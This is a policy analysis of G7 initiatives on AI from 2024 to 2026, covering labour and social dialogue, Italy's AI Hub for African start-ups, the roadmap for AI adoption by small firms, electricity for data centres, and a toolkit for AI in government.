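Employers and unions managed to write a joint statement, Labour 7 and Business 7's *Shaping the advancement of Artificial Intelligence through social dialogue*. Social dialogue means talks between employers, workers and often governments. The two groups called on G7 members to adopt rules and policies that would:

1. keep humans in control of AI;
2. involve workers and employers in designing and monitoring its use at work;
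3. set up permanent national and local bodies in which government, business and labour follow developments;
4. teach students of all ages about AI;
5. build the ILO's fundamental rights into AI policy, including collective bargaining;
6. help businesses and workers acquire the necessary skills;
7. share the benefits fairly with workers, including gains in productivity.

Notably, employers signed a call for "regulatory frameworks". The statement is more ambitious than the plan, which has "innovative channels" for exchanging information but no permanent three-way bodies. The plan also lists no measures for sharing productivity gains, although the ministers acknowledged concerns about fair pay.

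Both groups welcomed the plan, which they called the first international initiative of its kind with a strong focus on labour. They asked governments to follow it up over several years. They also offered to share news of company and sector agreements on AI and to join regular discussions.

The business and union groups' disagreements appear in what each published separately. *Leading the transitions together* (2024), the communiqué of the B7 business group, treats AI mainly as a source of growth and asks governments to align their industrial policies and invest in competitiveness. Unions wanted more control over how employers introduce AI. Luc Triangle, who leads the International Trade Union Confederation, demanded that workers take part in negotiations over new systems, according to TUAC's *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*. He also wanted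 an ILO convention on platform work.

The joint statement did not settle this dispute. It supports the right to collective bargaining in general, but calls only for "appropriate consultations" on the introduction of AI systems. An employer can consult the warehouse staff and still install the software over their objections. If the employer has to negotiate, the staff have a better chance of changing the targets or delaying the system.

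Veronica Nilsson, TUAC's general secretary, thought that the ministers had listened to some of the unions' concerns and described a fair way to introduce AI. But she said they had "avoided being specific about what they will actually do". She was right. The leaders had asked for concrete actions, and the ministers gave them a list of options.

### The plan under Canada

The ministers had asked the ILO and the OECD to support the plan and report on members' progress, but they set no date for reporting and did not say how to measure progress. Before any report appeared, the French Ministry of Labour cited both the plan and the joint statement of business and labour in its *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (February 2025), a voluntary text for companies.

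Under Canada's presidency, the leaders agreed at Kananaskis to advance the plan, and the labour ministers launched the compendium at an online meeting on 3 December 2025. The ministers also wanted to keep the G7's Employment Working Group as a permanent forum, so that officials would continue to meet whatever the next presidency's priorities were. They wanted AI adoption to be "innovative, widespread, and secure", but their communiqué, G7 (2025), has only a few sentences on AI, and none mentions collective bargaining, privacy or the monitoring of staff.

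The compendium still covers all six headings, and some of its examples are useful. In Germany, the construction industry's accident insurer used AI to choose which sites to inspect, and the share of visits that uncovered violations rose to 64 percent. In Italy, some collective agreements include binding transparency rules for management software.

The compendium is weak as a progress report. Governments chose what to submit, and it has no ratings or comparison with the situation before the plan. Many of the entries are older than the plan, including a 1989 EU directive on workplace safety. The Toronto research group gave members an average grade of 94 percent on a related Apulia promise, separate from the plan, that AI should foster equal opportunities at work (Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*).

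The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market*, published in July 2026, was more critical. It reviewed policies in almost the same areas as the plan and found that governments mostly relied on general labour law. Policies written specifically for AI were most developed for skills and adoption, where the plan requires least of employers, and were still at an early stage for privacy, transparency and accountability.

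### France and the G7 AI Training Hub

France's labour ministry prepared for the country's G7 presidency with a working group of officials, employers and unions, which held webinars on the action plan's themes. The G7 ministers met at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva on 9 June 2026 and published their communiqué, G7 (2026), the next day. They reaffirmed the plan, but their only new measure on AI concerned training.

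They "will establish" a G7 AI Training Hub, an interactive website hosted by the OECD. It is meant to give a comparable overview of public and private AI training programmes in member countries and help governments learn from one another. The hub will also offer a readiness test for small firms, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*.

The promise is firmer than anything in the 2024 lists because it names a product and an organisation to run it. It is also much smaller. The hub will be a catalogue, and the communiqué provides no money for courses and gives no launch date. Comparing courses could still help an official design a programme, especially if the comparison includes results such as how many people finished and found work, but the ministers did not ask for such results.

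The ministers said the training was meant to expand the use of AI in workplaces. A warehouse picker might learn to use new software, but nothing in the Geneva text would help her challenge its decisions. The ministers discussed the displacement of workers in connection with unfair competition between countries. They also planned a conference on labour mobility and careers in Paris on 14 December 2026, and another compendium to be published before it.

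ILO Director-General Houngbo wanted G7 members to do more. In *Ensuring decent work in the age of artificial intelligence*, written for the Evian summit, he reminded them of the 2024 plan and called for strong collective bargaining and rules on transparency, accountability and workers' data, as well as training.

A week after the Geneva meeting, the leaders at Evian ordered a study of how frontier models could affect labour markets, productivity and financial stability. They gave the task to finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts, according to The Straits Times, whose list did not include labour ministries.

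## The AI Hub for Sustainable Development and work with African countries

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is an Italian-funded programme, run by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), that gives African start-ups computing time, advice and business contacts. G7 leaders welcomed Italy's plan for it at Apulia in June 2024, and it opened in Rome a year later. By mid-2026 the Hub had helped between 120 and 130 start-ups. Canada and France kept it in the G7's texts on AI but included no money for it there.

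### Why Italy linked AI to Africa

Meloni presented the Mattei Plan, her government's strategy for Africa, in January 2024, the month Italy took over the G7 presidency. The plan is named after Enrico Mattei, who ran Italy's state oil company in the 1950s. UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025) puts its size at €5 billion. The plan covers energy, water, farming, health, education and infrastructure, which includes AI. The presidency gave Italy a chance to win the other members' support for this national policy, and the Apulia summit had a session on it.

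Italy also had a business interest. Its industry ministry, the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, funds the Hub. The Italian government told parliament in its annual report, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del Piano Mattei* (2026), that the Hub has "particular strategic importance" for Italy because it involves more than 150 Italian organisations and uses the country's strengths in supercomputing and aerospace.

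Africa needs more data centres, electricity and internet access, whatever Italy's motives. The continent has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of global data-centre capacity, according to the World Economic Forum. The Italian government reported that more than 600 million Africans have no electricity and that only 41 percent of the population has internet access.

For AI developers, the most important shortage is of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, Tsado and Lee (2024) looked at 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. About 1 percent had GPUs on site. Another 4 percent paid for them through cloud services, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95 percent used ordinary laptops or a free Google service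 with tight limits. A start-up in a G7 country might adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African one could wait up to six days. Zindi's members include learners, so the share with enough computing power is probably higher among working start-ups.

Data and skills are scarce too. Many African languages have little digital text or recorded speech for training models, and engineers who have never had access to a GPU cluster have had no chance to learn to run one.

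### Design, money and control

During its presidency, Italy sent a delegation to Addis Ababa to discuss the Hub with the African Union. The diplomat Vincenzo Del Monaco, who led the delegation, said that the Hub would concentrate on data, computing and talent, according to UNDP. The G7 leaders endorsed the Hub in June 2024. A month later, UNDP (2024) announced the first public report on its design, which included suggestions from AI communities in Africa.

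The Hub launched on 20 June 2025 at UNDP's offices in Rome, where 500 people from more than 60 countries attended. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) lists 25 partnerships announced that day. Meloni and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also announced two agreements to support the Hub, one with the Commission and one with Microsoft. UNDP wrote that these would "commit significant resources" but gave no amounts.

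The Italian industry ministry provides €14.9 million over three years and leads the Hub jointly with UNDP. The Hub's director, Keyzom Ngodup Massally, is also responsible for UNDP's digital and AI programmes, according to Adnkronos' *Ai*. The Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) mentions an executive steering group with African leadership. It does not name the group's members or explain whether they can change the budget or the programmes, so it is hard to judge how much control they have.

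The Hub works with the countries of the Mattei Plan. There were 14 at the launch: Algeria, Angola, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Mauritania, Morocco, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, Tanzania and Tunisia. Italy added the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Rwanda and Zambia in March 2026.

### How a start-up or a government gets help

Start-ups that need computing power can apply to the Compute Accelerator. The first round ran for six months from October 2025 and had two tracks, according to UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025). One track had 20 places for companies that already had customers and could use GPUs at once, and the other had 100 for promising companies at an earlier stage. Research teams and individual entrepreneurs from the 14 countries could also apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens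 for African AI Innovators*. Successful applicants received time on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna that the Italian consortium Cineca operates, or credits for Microsoft and Amazon cloud services. They also received technical mentoring and help with hiring. The Hub received 376 expressions of interest, about three for every place.

The AI Infrastructure Builder Programme, which received 135 applications, is for companies that want to build data centres, cloud services or the power and payment systems that support them. According to UNDP's *AI Infrastructure Builders Application* (2025), the programme offers help with business plans, introductions to governments and help finding seed capital. Companies must raise the money for construction elsewhere.

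Governments are partners in particular projects. In Kenya, the agriculture ministry and the national space agency are working with the Hub, the Italian Space Agency, Microsoft and others to combine satellite data with AI. They plan to produce national crop maps, harvest forecasts and early warnings of drought and other climate risks. Kenya, Ghana and Ivory Coast are also partners in the infrastructure programme, and could use it to find companies and lenders for a data centre.

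A smaller programme, Cyber4Africa, assesses start-ups' security and trains their staff, partly at a Cisco centre in Nairobi. In February 2026, Italy signed an agreement with India and Kenya that covers local languages. The three governments planned 15 uses of AI that year, giving priority to tools that turn speech in African languages into text, according to iAfrica's *Italy, India, Kenya Sign Landmark AI Cooperation Agreement*. The Italian government's report calls the document only a letter of intent.

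### What the Hub had delivered by late 2026

The Hub's main achievement is the 1.5 million GPU hours provided by Cineca, equivalent to about 170 GPUs running continuously for a year. The World Economic Forum put Africa's unmet demand for computing time to train models at 7 million GPU hours over three years, of which the Hub's contribution would cover about a fifth. That is a lot for such a small budget, although the published totals do not show how many of the hours start-ups have used.

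Some of the companies have working products. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reports that Chestify AI Labs, which makes software for reading chest X-rays, has screened nearly 50,000 patients. Crane AI Labs became the first African language-technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer when it used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language. DeepLeaf, whose software detects crop diseases, agreed to have an Italian agricultural institute test its models. UNDP does not separate what the companies achieved with the Hub's help from what they had done before.

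The June 2026 event in Bologna where DeepLeaf signed its agreement produced seven partnerships, which vary in their value to the start-ups. The DeepLeaf agreement provides a scientific check that a young company would struggle to arrange alone, whereas an Italian supplier of refurbished phones and laptops only "expressed interest" in providing devices.

The Hub's targets have shrunk. Days before the launch, Adolfo Urso, the industry minister, said it would support around 500,000 local start-ups over three years. Its €14.9 million in funding would have come to about €30 for each. A year later the government was aiming for up to 15 accelerator programmes by 2028 and "thousands" of innovators and small firms. The new target is much more believable, but the report to parliament does not mention the old one or explain the change.

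Announcements about the Hub often combine money already provided with money that partners hope to raise. *A Torino un forum strategico sull'IA per rafforzare la cooperazione* (AGI, 2026) credits the Hub with more than 30 partnerships worth "several billion dollars" in total. No public budget for the Hub is close to that size, so the figure probably includes investment that partners hope to attract. The table separates the two kinds of money, using figures from the Italian government, the embassy and iAfrica.

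| Item | Amount | Provider | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hub's budget | €14.9 million over three years | Italian industry ministry | Allocated; no figure for spending |
| Supercomputer time | 1.5 million GPU hours | Cineca | Provided to start-ups |
| Cloud credits | About $3 million | Microsoft and Amazon | Provided to start-ups |
| Digital Flagship, a related programme in four countries | €2.7 million | Italy, through UNDP | Assigned for technical assistance |
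| Money that Digital Flagship aims to raise | Up to €80 million | Grants, investors and partners | Target |
| Venture fund for African start-ups | €50 million | Two private Italian firms | Announced in February 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion | African Development Bank, UNDP, private partners | Target |

The last item, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, is by far the largest. The bank, UNDP and the Hub began designing it in Nairobi in February 2026, and hope it will create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. That is about $220 of investment per job, so the forecast must rely on AI raising growth across whole economies. In October the bank and UNDP were moving the initiative from launch to delivery (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*).

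### What Canada and France added

At Kananaskis in June 2025, three days before the Hub opened, the G7 leaders acknowledged developing countries' fear of being shut out of AI and promised to expand partnerships with them "to increase access to AI for everyone". They said they would help fill gaps in infrastructure and skills, invest in locally led AI projects, and voluntarily share knowledge with local universities. They set no budget or deadline and did not say how many countries the commitment would cover. They planned to carry it out by "aligning" existing efforts, including the Hub, Canada's AI for Development programme and Germany's FAIR Forward.

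Canada added CAD 1.5 million of its own through its International Development Research Centre (IDRC) to fund computing infrastructure for researchers in poorer countries, according to IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025). This was in addition to CAD 16 million for AI for Development, a programme that began in 2020 and has a total of CAD 110 million from Canada and Britain. The programme pays for research and policy centres as well as technology, so it covers work that the Hub, which focuses on companies, mostly doesn't do.

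The G7 members share a general aim, but each pays for its own separate programmes. FAIR Forward has trained more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia, according to UNDP and BMZ's *2026 Implementation Snapshot* (2026), though a short course is much cheaper than months of GPU time. Japan gives $1 million a year to AI UniPods, a network of innovation centres that UNDP supports in Africa. iAfrica's *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators* describes a new residency at one of these centres.

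Under the French presidency, the digital ministers agreed in May 2026 to "continue to align our efforts" through the Hub and similar initiatives. The G7 declaration credits the Hub with deepening partnerships with Africa on AI adoption, computing and start-ups. The ministers also welcomed more developing countries into the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose member governments support the Hiroshima principles. According to the Italian government, the leaders named the Mattei Plan in a separate declaration on international partnerships at Evian in June.

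The Hub's emphasis on business may have helped it keep the members' support while the United States was cutting foreign aid. Democratic and Republican staff from the US House foreign affairs committee attended a consultation on the Hub in Rome. Adnkronos reported that participants discussed trade and investment as a complement to aid.

### Criticisms and replies

Italy's contribution is small compared with the need: it is less than a thousandth of the $30 billion shortfall in African computing investment that UNDP cited in its launch announcement. The Hub's backers reply that its purpose is to attract private investment. In *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*, published in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, Del Monaco (by then Italy's ambassador to Kenya), Massally and Philip Thigo (Kenya's technology envoy) wrote that the Nairobi forum was meant to build market-based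 partnerships outside official aid. This answers the concern about scale only if the investment arrives, and outsiders have little information with which to check. *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del Piano Mattei* (2026), an Italian parliamentary briefing published by Policy Maker, found that the government's information on Mattei Plan projects was often uneven and did not always include their financial value.

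Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more serious objection, because most of the computing power the Hub has delivered is in Italy or belongs to American companies. When a start-up's allocation runs out, it has to find another donor or pay commercial prices. Tsado and Lee had warned about this in a 2024 article for UNDP itself. In their experience, leading researchers used up cloud credits within months, rarely got the newest chips and learned nothing about installing or running them.

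Tsado and Lee preferred to install GPUs in Africa. They estimated that $1 million in cloud credits would support 10 start-ups for two years at five hours a day. The same money spent on local chips would support 15 start-ups for at least five years at ten hours a day, which is more than seven times as many hours in total. The estimate is rough, and the cloud prices in their article are inconsistent. Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, also works on local installations. Tsado and Lee accepted that the risks of local installation had deterred donors, and called cloud credits a decent option in some cases. But even if local chips provided only twice as many hours, they would leave equipment and skills in Africa.

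In the Standard article, Del Monaco, Massally and Thigo largely accepted the goal of local control, arguing that African countries should own critical parts of their AI systems while staying compatible with foreign ones. They warned against copying the largest data centres, which can need hundreds of megawatts, more than many national grids can spare. They thought smaller centres that match the local power supply would suit Africa better. The infrastructure programme could lead to such centres, and in Bologna African and Italian organisations agreed to work on modular designs for unreliable grids. So far, the Hub has made much more progress in lending foreign computers than in building African ones.

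African governments have other suppliers. Decode39, an Italian news site, reported that the Chinese company Huawei had started free AI courses for more than 25,000 students in Egypt, one of the Hub's original partners. Such competition may give African governments more bargaining power, but it does not make them independent of foreign suppliers.

Critics can also argue that Rome sets the priorities, which Italian officials have consistently denied. UNDP's *Equitable AI for Africa* quotes Valentino Valentini, Italy's deputy industry minister, as saying that Africa "must be a true partner in shaping the future of AI". Robert Opp, the Hub's interim director at its launch, said that African priorities shaped every part of its programmes. The focus on computing matches what Tsado and Lee asked for. At the Nairobi forum, Thigo described the partnership as a move beyond traditional aid towards the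 "co-creation of future economic capability". Lelapa AI, an African company that builds language models, has similarly demanded access, rather than charity, from the wider industry.

However, most of the African praise for the Hub comes from its partners. Thigo's government organised the Nairobi forum jointly with Italy, and the founders whom UNDP quotes have received help from the Hub. The choice of countries is better evidence of who makes the Hub's decisions. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies and home to many of its technology companies, are not among the 18 because they are not in the Mattei Plan, and Italy's government decides which countries join the plan.

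## The 2025 Kananaskis statement and the push for AI adoption by business

The G7 leaders issued a five-page statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada, on 17 June 2025. Its main aim was to get more public bodies and small firms to use the technology. By the end of the year, it had led to a guide for governments on AI in small firms, a toolkit for the firms and a work plan on electricity for data centres.

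### Why Canada chose short statements

Canada had little time to prepare for the Kananaskis summit. Mark Carney, a former central banker, became prime minister only in March 2025 and fought an election in April. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January and soon imposed tariffs on Canada and most other allies. When Canada last hosted the summit, in Charlevoix in 2018, sherpas worked through two nights on a communiqué, and the leaders had to settle a dispute over the phrase "rules-based international order". Trump withdrew his support for the text after leaving the summit.

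Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa at Charlevoix, said in Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A* that his team had concluded a chair's statement would be better than a communiqué on which members might not agree. France used one at Biarritz the following year, along with nine agreed statements on particular subjects, so Carney had a precedent.

According to *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals* (Smith and Snyder, 2025), Carney asked the other leaders for short statements on specific outcomes because a dispute over a subject such as Ukraine could have sunk a longer text. The leaders agreed on six statements, which covered AI, critical minerals, quantum technology, wildfires, migrant smuggling and governments that threaten people abroad, as listed in the chair's summary (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States endorsed the AI statement even though Trump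 left a day early, because officials had negotiated many of the details in advance.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, saw the lack of a communiqué as a sign of deep divisions. The divisions were real, but issuing separate statements kept them from disrupting the work on AI. Smith and Snyder noted that earlier summits had focused more on common guidelines for AI, whereas this one promoted its use. The leaders' statement on AI omitted the severe risks listed in the Hiroshima code.

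### What the leaders promised

The G7 (2025) leaders' statement has four parts, and only the one on energy has a deadline.

| Part | Main promise | Who was to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | Speed up the use of AI in government, partly through a "Grand Challenge" | Canada as host; a new G7 AI Network; "relevant Ministers" to explore investments | None |
| Small firms | Carry out an AI Adoption Roadmap | Member governments together, with the OECD helping on a blueprint | None |
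| Energy | Cooperate on power for data centres and on more efficient AI | "Relevant Ministers", who were to deliver a work plan | End of 2025 |
| Developing countries | Expand access to AI by aligning existing programmes | Member governments; "interested" members to strengthen a group of funders | None |

The leaders wanted to prepare workers for AI, mainly by advancing the 2024 labour action plan, and to encourage more girls and women to enter technical fields. But Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) pointed out that they did not explain how they would prevent large-scale job losses.

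### How many firms use AI

Canada concentrated on small firms because they use AI much less than large ones, even within the same industry, according to the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), the discussion paper written for Canada's presidency. In 2024, 20.4 percent of firms with 50 to 249 employees used AI, about half the share among larger firms but well above the share among firms with 10 to 49.

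In 2025, 52 percent of large firms and 17.4 percent of small ones used AI, according to OECD (2026). The share for all firms was 20.2 percent, up from 8.7 percent two years earlier. Between 2024 and 2025, the gap between large and small firms grew from 28 to almost 35 percentage points. But use grew proportionally faster among small firms, so large firms went from being 3.4 times as likely as small ones to use AI to 3.0 times as likely.

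These figures count any use of AI, so a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a factory that inspects every product with AI. In one OECD survey, only 29 percent of the small and medium-sized firms using generative AI used it in their core activities. Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* reports that 61 percent of small and medium-sized firms in a separate 2026 OECD survey used AI, but that survey's sample was not representative.

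Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The G7's *The SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) gives the share of large companies using AI as 48.2 percent in Germany and 7.2 percent in the United States, with a caution that the surveys used different methods. A few months later, census data put the American figure at around 37 percent, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Growth in adoption alone is unlikely to explain the fivefold difference between the two American figures, so the surveys probably counted different things.

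### What the Roadmap produced by December

The AI Adoption Roadmap, an annex to the leaders' statement, has four parts: support programmes, a blueprint, exchanges of skilled people, and trust. The industry, digital and technology ministers reported on all four in Montréal on 9 December 2025.

For the first part, the leaders intended to promote programmes that give small firms computing power, expert advice and training, but they set no amount of money. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists what the G7 members were already doing or planned to do. Some of these measures fit the promise well, including Canada's CAD 174 million over three years for domestic adoption programmes, France's €24 million fund to guarantee bank loans for AI projects, and Britain's offer of free supercomputer access for small firms.

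Other entries have little to do with small firms in G7 countries. Italy listed the AI Hub for African start-ups, and Germany listed its training programme for developing countries. The United States listed its AI Action Plan, which includes exporting American AI, and gave no sum for small firms. Britain listed an AI plan that was five months older than the Roadmap. The list provides little evidence that the Roadmap led any government to spend more.

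The second part produced the Blueprint, which Canada wrote with input from the other members. It borrows a taxonomy, or classification, of firms from the OECD's discussion paper. The OECD sorts firms by their general digital skills and equipment, the complexity of their AI tools and how much of the business uses them. This gives four groups:

- **AI Novices** try ready-made tools on isolated tasks. A small coffee roaster, for example, writes product descriptions with ChatGPT.
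- **AI Optimisers** use mostly ready-made tools across several parts of the business, like a bag manufacturer that analyses its production capacity and automates some of its workflows.
- **AI Explorers** experiment with customised tools, usually on a small scale. One wholesaler built AI agents that answer buyers' questions and translate their messages.
- **AI Champions**, which the Blueprint calls Transformers, use AI in most of their operations. A biotech company, for instance, built its own models to look for treatments for rare diseases.

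The classification is meant to help governments match support to each firm's needs. A novice may need a short course and a decent internet connection, while an explorer may need specialist staff and more computing power. A complex subsidy would probably do little for a firm that lacks basic digital tools.

The ministers welcomed the Blueprint in a separate, more cautious text, the G7 (2025) statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint. The Blueprint lists things that "G7 countries should" do, but the ministers only "see value in" many of them. Canada also blamed weak competition and over-reliance on "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, for high prices and restrictive terms. The ministers wrote only that the available infrastructure does not always meet small firms' needs. The biggest hyperscalers are American, which may explain the softer wording.

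The third part, talent exchange, had produced little by December. The leaders had wanted to send people with AI skills across borders to work with businesses. Canada gave the task to Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that arranges research internships. Mitacs planned to invite proposals in 2026, partly to gauge interest. The G7 ministers said in their declaration that they planned to support opportunities for students, although the leaders had also wanted to exchange more experienced people.

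For the fourth part, Canada held an online workshop in July on how small firms could apply the Hiroshima principles. The workshop and a follow-up survey had more than 260 participants from 26 countries. They most often had trouble with the principles on assessing risks, dealing with problems after a system is in use, and adopting technical standards. This is understandable, since the G7 wrote the principles for developers of advanced AI.

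The result was the G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its most practical advice is to buy higher-risk systems from a supplier that has already tested them, and to keep checking how they perform. If a customer-service chatbot keeps giving wrong answers, for example, the firm may need help from the developer. The toolkit directs firms to a Canadian list of approved suppliers, a standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees and an OECD database of AI incidents. It also recommends a Council of Europe method for assessing effects on human rights and democracy, which includes consulting the people affected, though few firms with ten employees will have time for this.

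The rest of the Montréal declaration covers quantum technology, semiconductors, secure supply chains and the movement of data between countries. Its AI section mainly records the year's work and sets no target for how many small firms should use AI.

### One coffee roaster and the Blueprint

The Blueprint has six groups of recommendations. To see what they offer, suppose the coffee roaster has 12 employees and wants software to forecast its weekly orders so it can roast the right amount.

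1. **Connectivity.** The software runs online. If the roastery is in the countryside, public investment could give it faster and cheaper broadband.
2. **AI infrastructure.** The government could provide credits for cloud services and help create a marketplace of certified tools. Shared supercomputers would be of no use to a firm that isn't building its own model.
3. **Strategy and culture.** The owner would learn enough about AI to write a short plan. She could test the software on one type of coffee, compare its forecasts with actual sales and extend it only if it worked.
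4. **Skills.** Her staff could attend a course shared with other food producers, and a student intern could help organise years of sales records.
5. **Finance.** A public guarantee could make a bank more willing to lend to her, and the local chamber of commerce could offer advice along with the money. Several roasters could also buy licences together.
6. **Regulation.** A simple checklist would explain what she may do with customers' data.

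This support would be useful, especially the advice to start with one narrow problem. But she would get it only if her government or a business association provided it. If she downloaded the Blueprint herself, she would find 15 pages written mostly for officials, with no prices or product comparisons.

She also could not tell from the eight case studies whether the software was worth buying. Some report impressive results, such as a strawberry-picking robot that cut labour costs by 30 percent, but none gives the cost of the system. Lower labour costs also probably mean fewer hours for strawberry pickers, which is hard to reconcile with the ministers' hope that AI will leave workers "empowered—not displaced".

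### Electricity for AI

The leaders recognised that wider use of AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, helped Canada with this part of the statement, according to the IEA's *Canada 2025*. In April 2025 the IEA had forecast that data centres' electricity use would more than double between 2024 and 2030, from about 415 terawatt-hours a year to about 945, slightly more than Japan's total consumption.

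The energy ministers published their Energy and AI Work Plan (G7, 2025) on 31 October, two months before the deadline, after meeting in Toronto. The plan has eight points but no demand forecast, target or budget. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed it.

Some of the points concern the supply of power. The ministers wanted to build data centres where the grid can support them, add generation and storage, and examine risks in the supply of equipment. Other points concern demand. A data centre can reduce the spare capacity the grid needs by postponing some computing, such as part of a training run, when electricity is scarce. Developers can also use smaller models for simple tasks. The remaining points promote protection against cyberattacks and the use of AI in the energy industry itself, for example to forecast demand.

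The ministers avoided choosing between energy sources. They supported "a wide range of technologies and sources" and repeatedly added that measures should fit domestic priorities. The plan does not mention climate change, renewable energy or nuclear power. Leaving the choice open probably made agreement easier, since the Trump administration wanted more fossil fuel production (Boak and Gillies, 2025, *G7 summit in Canada won't release a joint statement as world leaders*). It also means that almost any new power station could count as carrying out the plan.

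The ministers said that energy must remain affordable, but did not settle whether data-centre owners or other customers should pay for new power lines. They also made it voluntary for companies to measure and report their models' energy use, which is a serious weakness because grid planners need such data to judge how much capacity to build. But they went further on jobs than the leaders had in June, promising an approach in the energy industry that "does not replace workforces".

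### Whether firms need the G7's help

The economic case for adoption is mainly that AI could raise productivity. An OECD study cited in the discussion paper estimated that AI could add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in G7 countries over the next decade. The top of that range is close to 1.5 points, the highest estimate for the American computing boom of the mid-1990s. Even a gain in the middle of the range would be valuable to countries with ageing populations and slow growth.

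Evidence from individual firms is weaker. Firms that use AI are often at least 4 percent more productive than similar firms that do not, but much of the difference exists because firms that are already productive and digitally advanced are more likely to adopt AI. The advantage shrinks considerably once economists account for firms' existing technology and skills. Productivity can fall at first, while a company reorganises its work. A government that simply paid firms to buy AI could therefore raise adoption without making the firms much more productive.

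One objection to the G7's push is that firms can adopt AI without government help. The share of small firms using AI rose from 7 to 17.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to the ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), and the Blueprint came out only in the last month of that period. A study of the euro area, reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), also found that smaller firms were more likely than larger ones to consider AI irrelevant to their work, and some of them may be right.

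The objection is less convincing for skills and finance. The euro-area study found that a lack of skills was the most common barrier for firms that used little or no AI. A small employer may hesitate to pay for training if the worker can then leave for a better-paid job, and a small firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a new system. These are reasonable grounds for public courses, advice and loan guarantees, but national and local governments can provide all three, and several G7 members already did.

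The G7 is more useful for problems that one country cannot solve alone. A small exporter would save money if its markets had compatible rules on AI and data. The Blueprint recommends continued work on this, but the ministers said only that greater compatibility "can" reduce the burden on small firms. Common survey questions would also cost little and would let governments compare which support programmes work, but the ministers did not commit to them in the Montréal texts.

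## AI in government, from the 2024 toolkit to Canada's GovAI Grand Challenge

Governments buy and use AI as well as regulate it. In October 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 published a guide to AI for public officials. Canada launched an international competition to design new tools in November 2025, and seven entries won small grants in March 2026. Canada then published a roadmap and a directory to help governments reuse one another's systems.

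### The 2024 toolkit

In March 2024, the G7's digital ministers welcomed plans for a guide to AI in the public sector, and Italy sent members a questionnaire the next month. The OECD and UNESCO turned the answers into the *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), which came out at a ministerial meeting in Como on 15 October.

The 21 questions covered each government's strategy, the bodies in charge, current uses of AI, oversight, and the conditions AI projects need. Most had a list of answers to choose from or rank. Because governments were describing their own work, the toolkit is more reliable on what they were trying than on how well it worked.

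About half of the uses members reported aimed to make internal work more efficient. Roughly a fifth helped with oversight, such as detecting fraud, and another fifth helped make services more responsive. Few involved policymaking.

The toolkit divides a project into five stages: framing the problem, generating ideas, building a prototype, running a pilot and scaling up. Monitoring and consultation continue throughout. The toolkit recommends small steps, so that an agency finds out what users need and whether its data are good enough before it commits to a large system.

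Poor data are one of the main obstacles. Departments often keep their records separately and without common standards, so a system that works in one office may be useless in the next. Governments also lack skilled staff, computing infrastructure and purchasing rules suited to AI. Some remedies were already under way in 2024. The United States, for example, had set up a task force to speed up hiring of AI specialists, and Italy was writing purchasing guidelines.

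The national cases seldom include measured results. Italy's social security agency, INPS, receives more than 4 million certified emails a year, which staff used to forward by hand to 450 local offices. Software now reads and forwards them. The OECD and UNESCO credit the software with faster replies but give no figures for the time saved or for emails sent to the wrong office.

Aidan, a chatbot run by the American federal student aid office, answers common questions about financial aid. In just over two years, 2.6 million people sent it more than 11 million messages. These figures don't measure the quality of its answers, since a chatbot that answered poorly could also receive many messages.

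The US Treasury uses AI to detect cheque fraud in near real time. According to the toolkit, the system has sped up the recovery of money, but the case study gives figures only for suspected fraud. More than 680,000 reports of suspicious activity were linked to cheque fraud in 2022, nearly twice as many as in 2021.

On safeguards, the toolkit mostly presents what members already do:

- Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire about risks before they use an automated decision system, and publish the results. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation in plain language.
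- French public bodies must state in a decision that an algorithm influenced it, and publish general information about the main algorithms they use.
- British government departments must publish how and why they use algorithmic tools that strongly influence decisions or deal directly with the public.

UNESCO's own method, which it designed for governments buying AI, begins with a more basic question: whether automation is the best solution at all.

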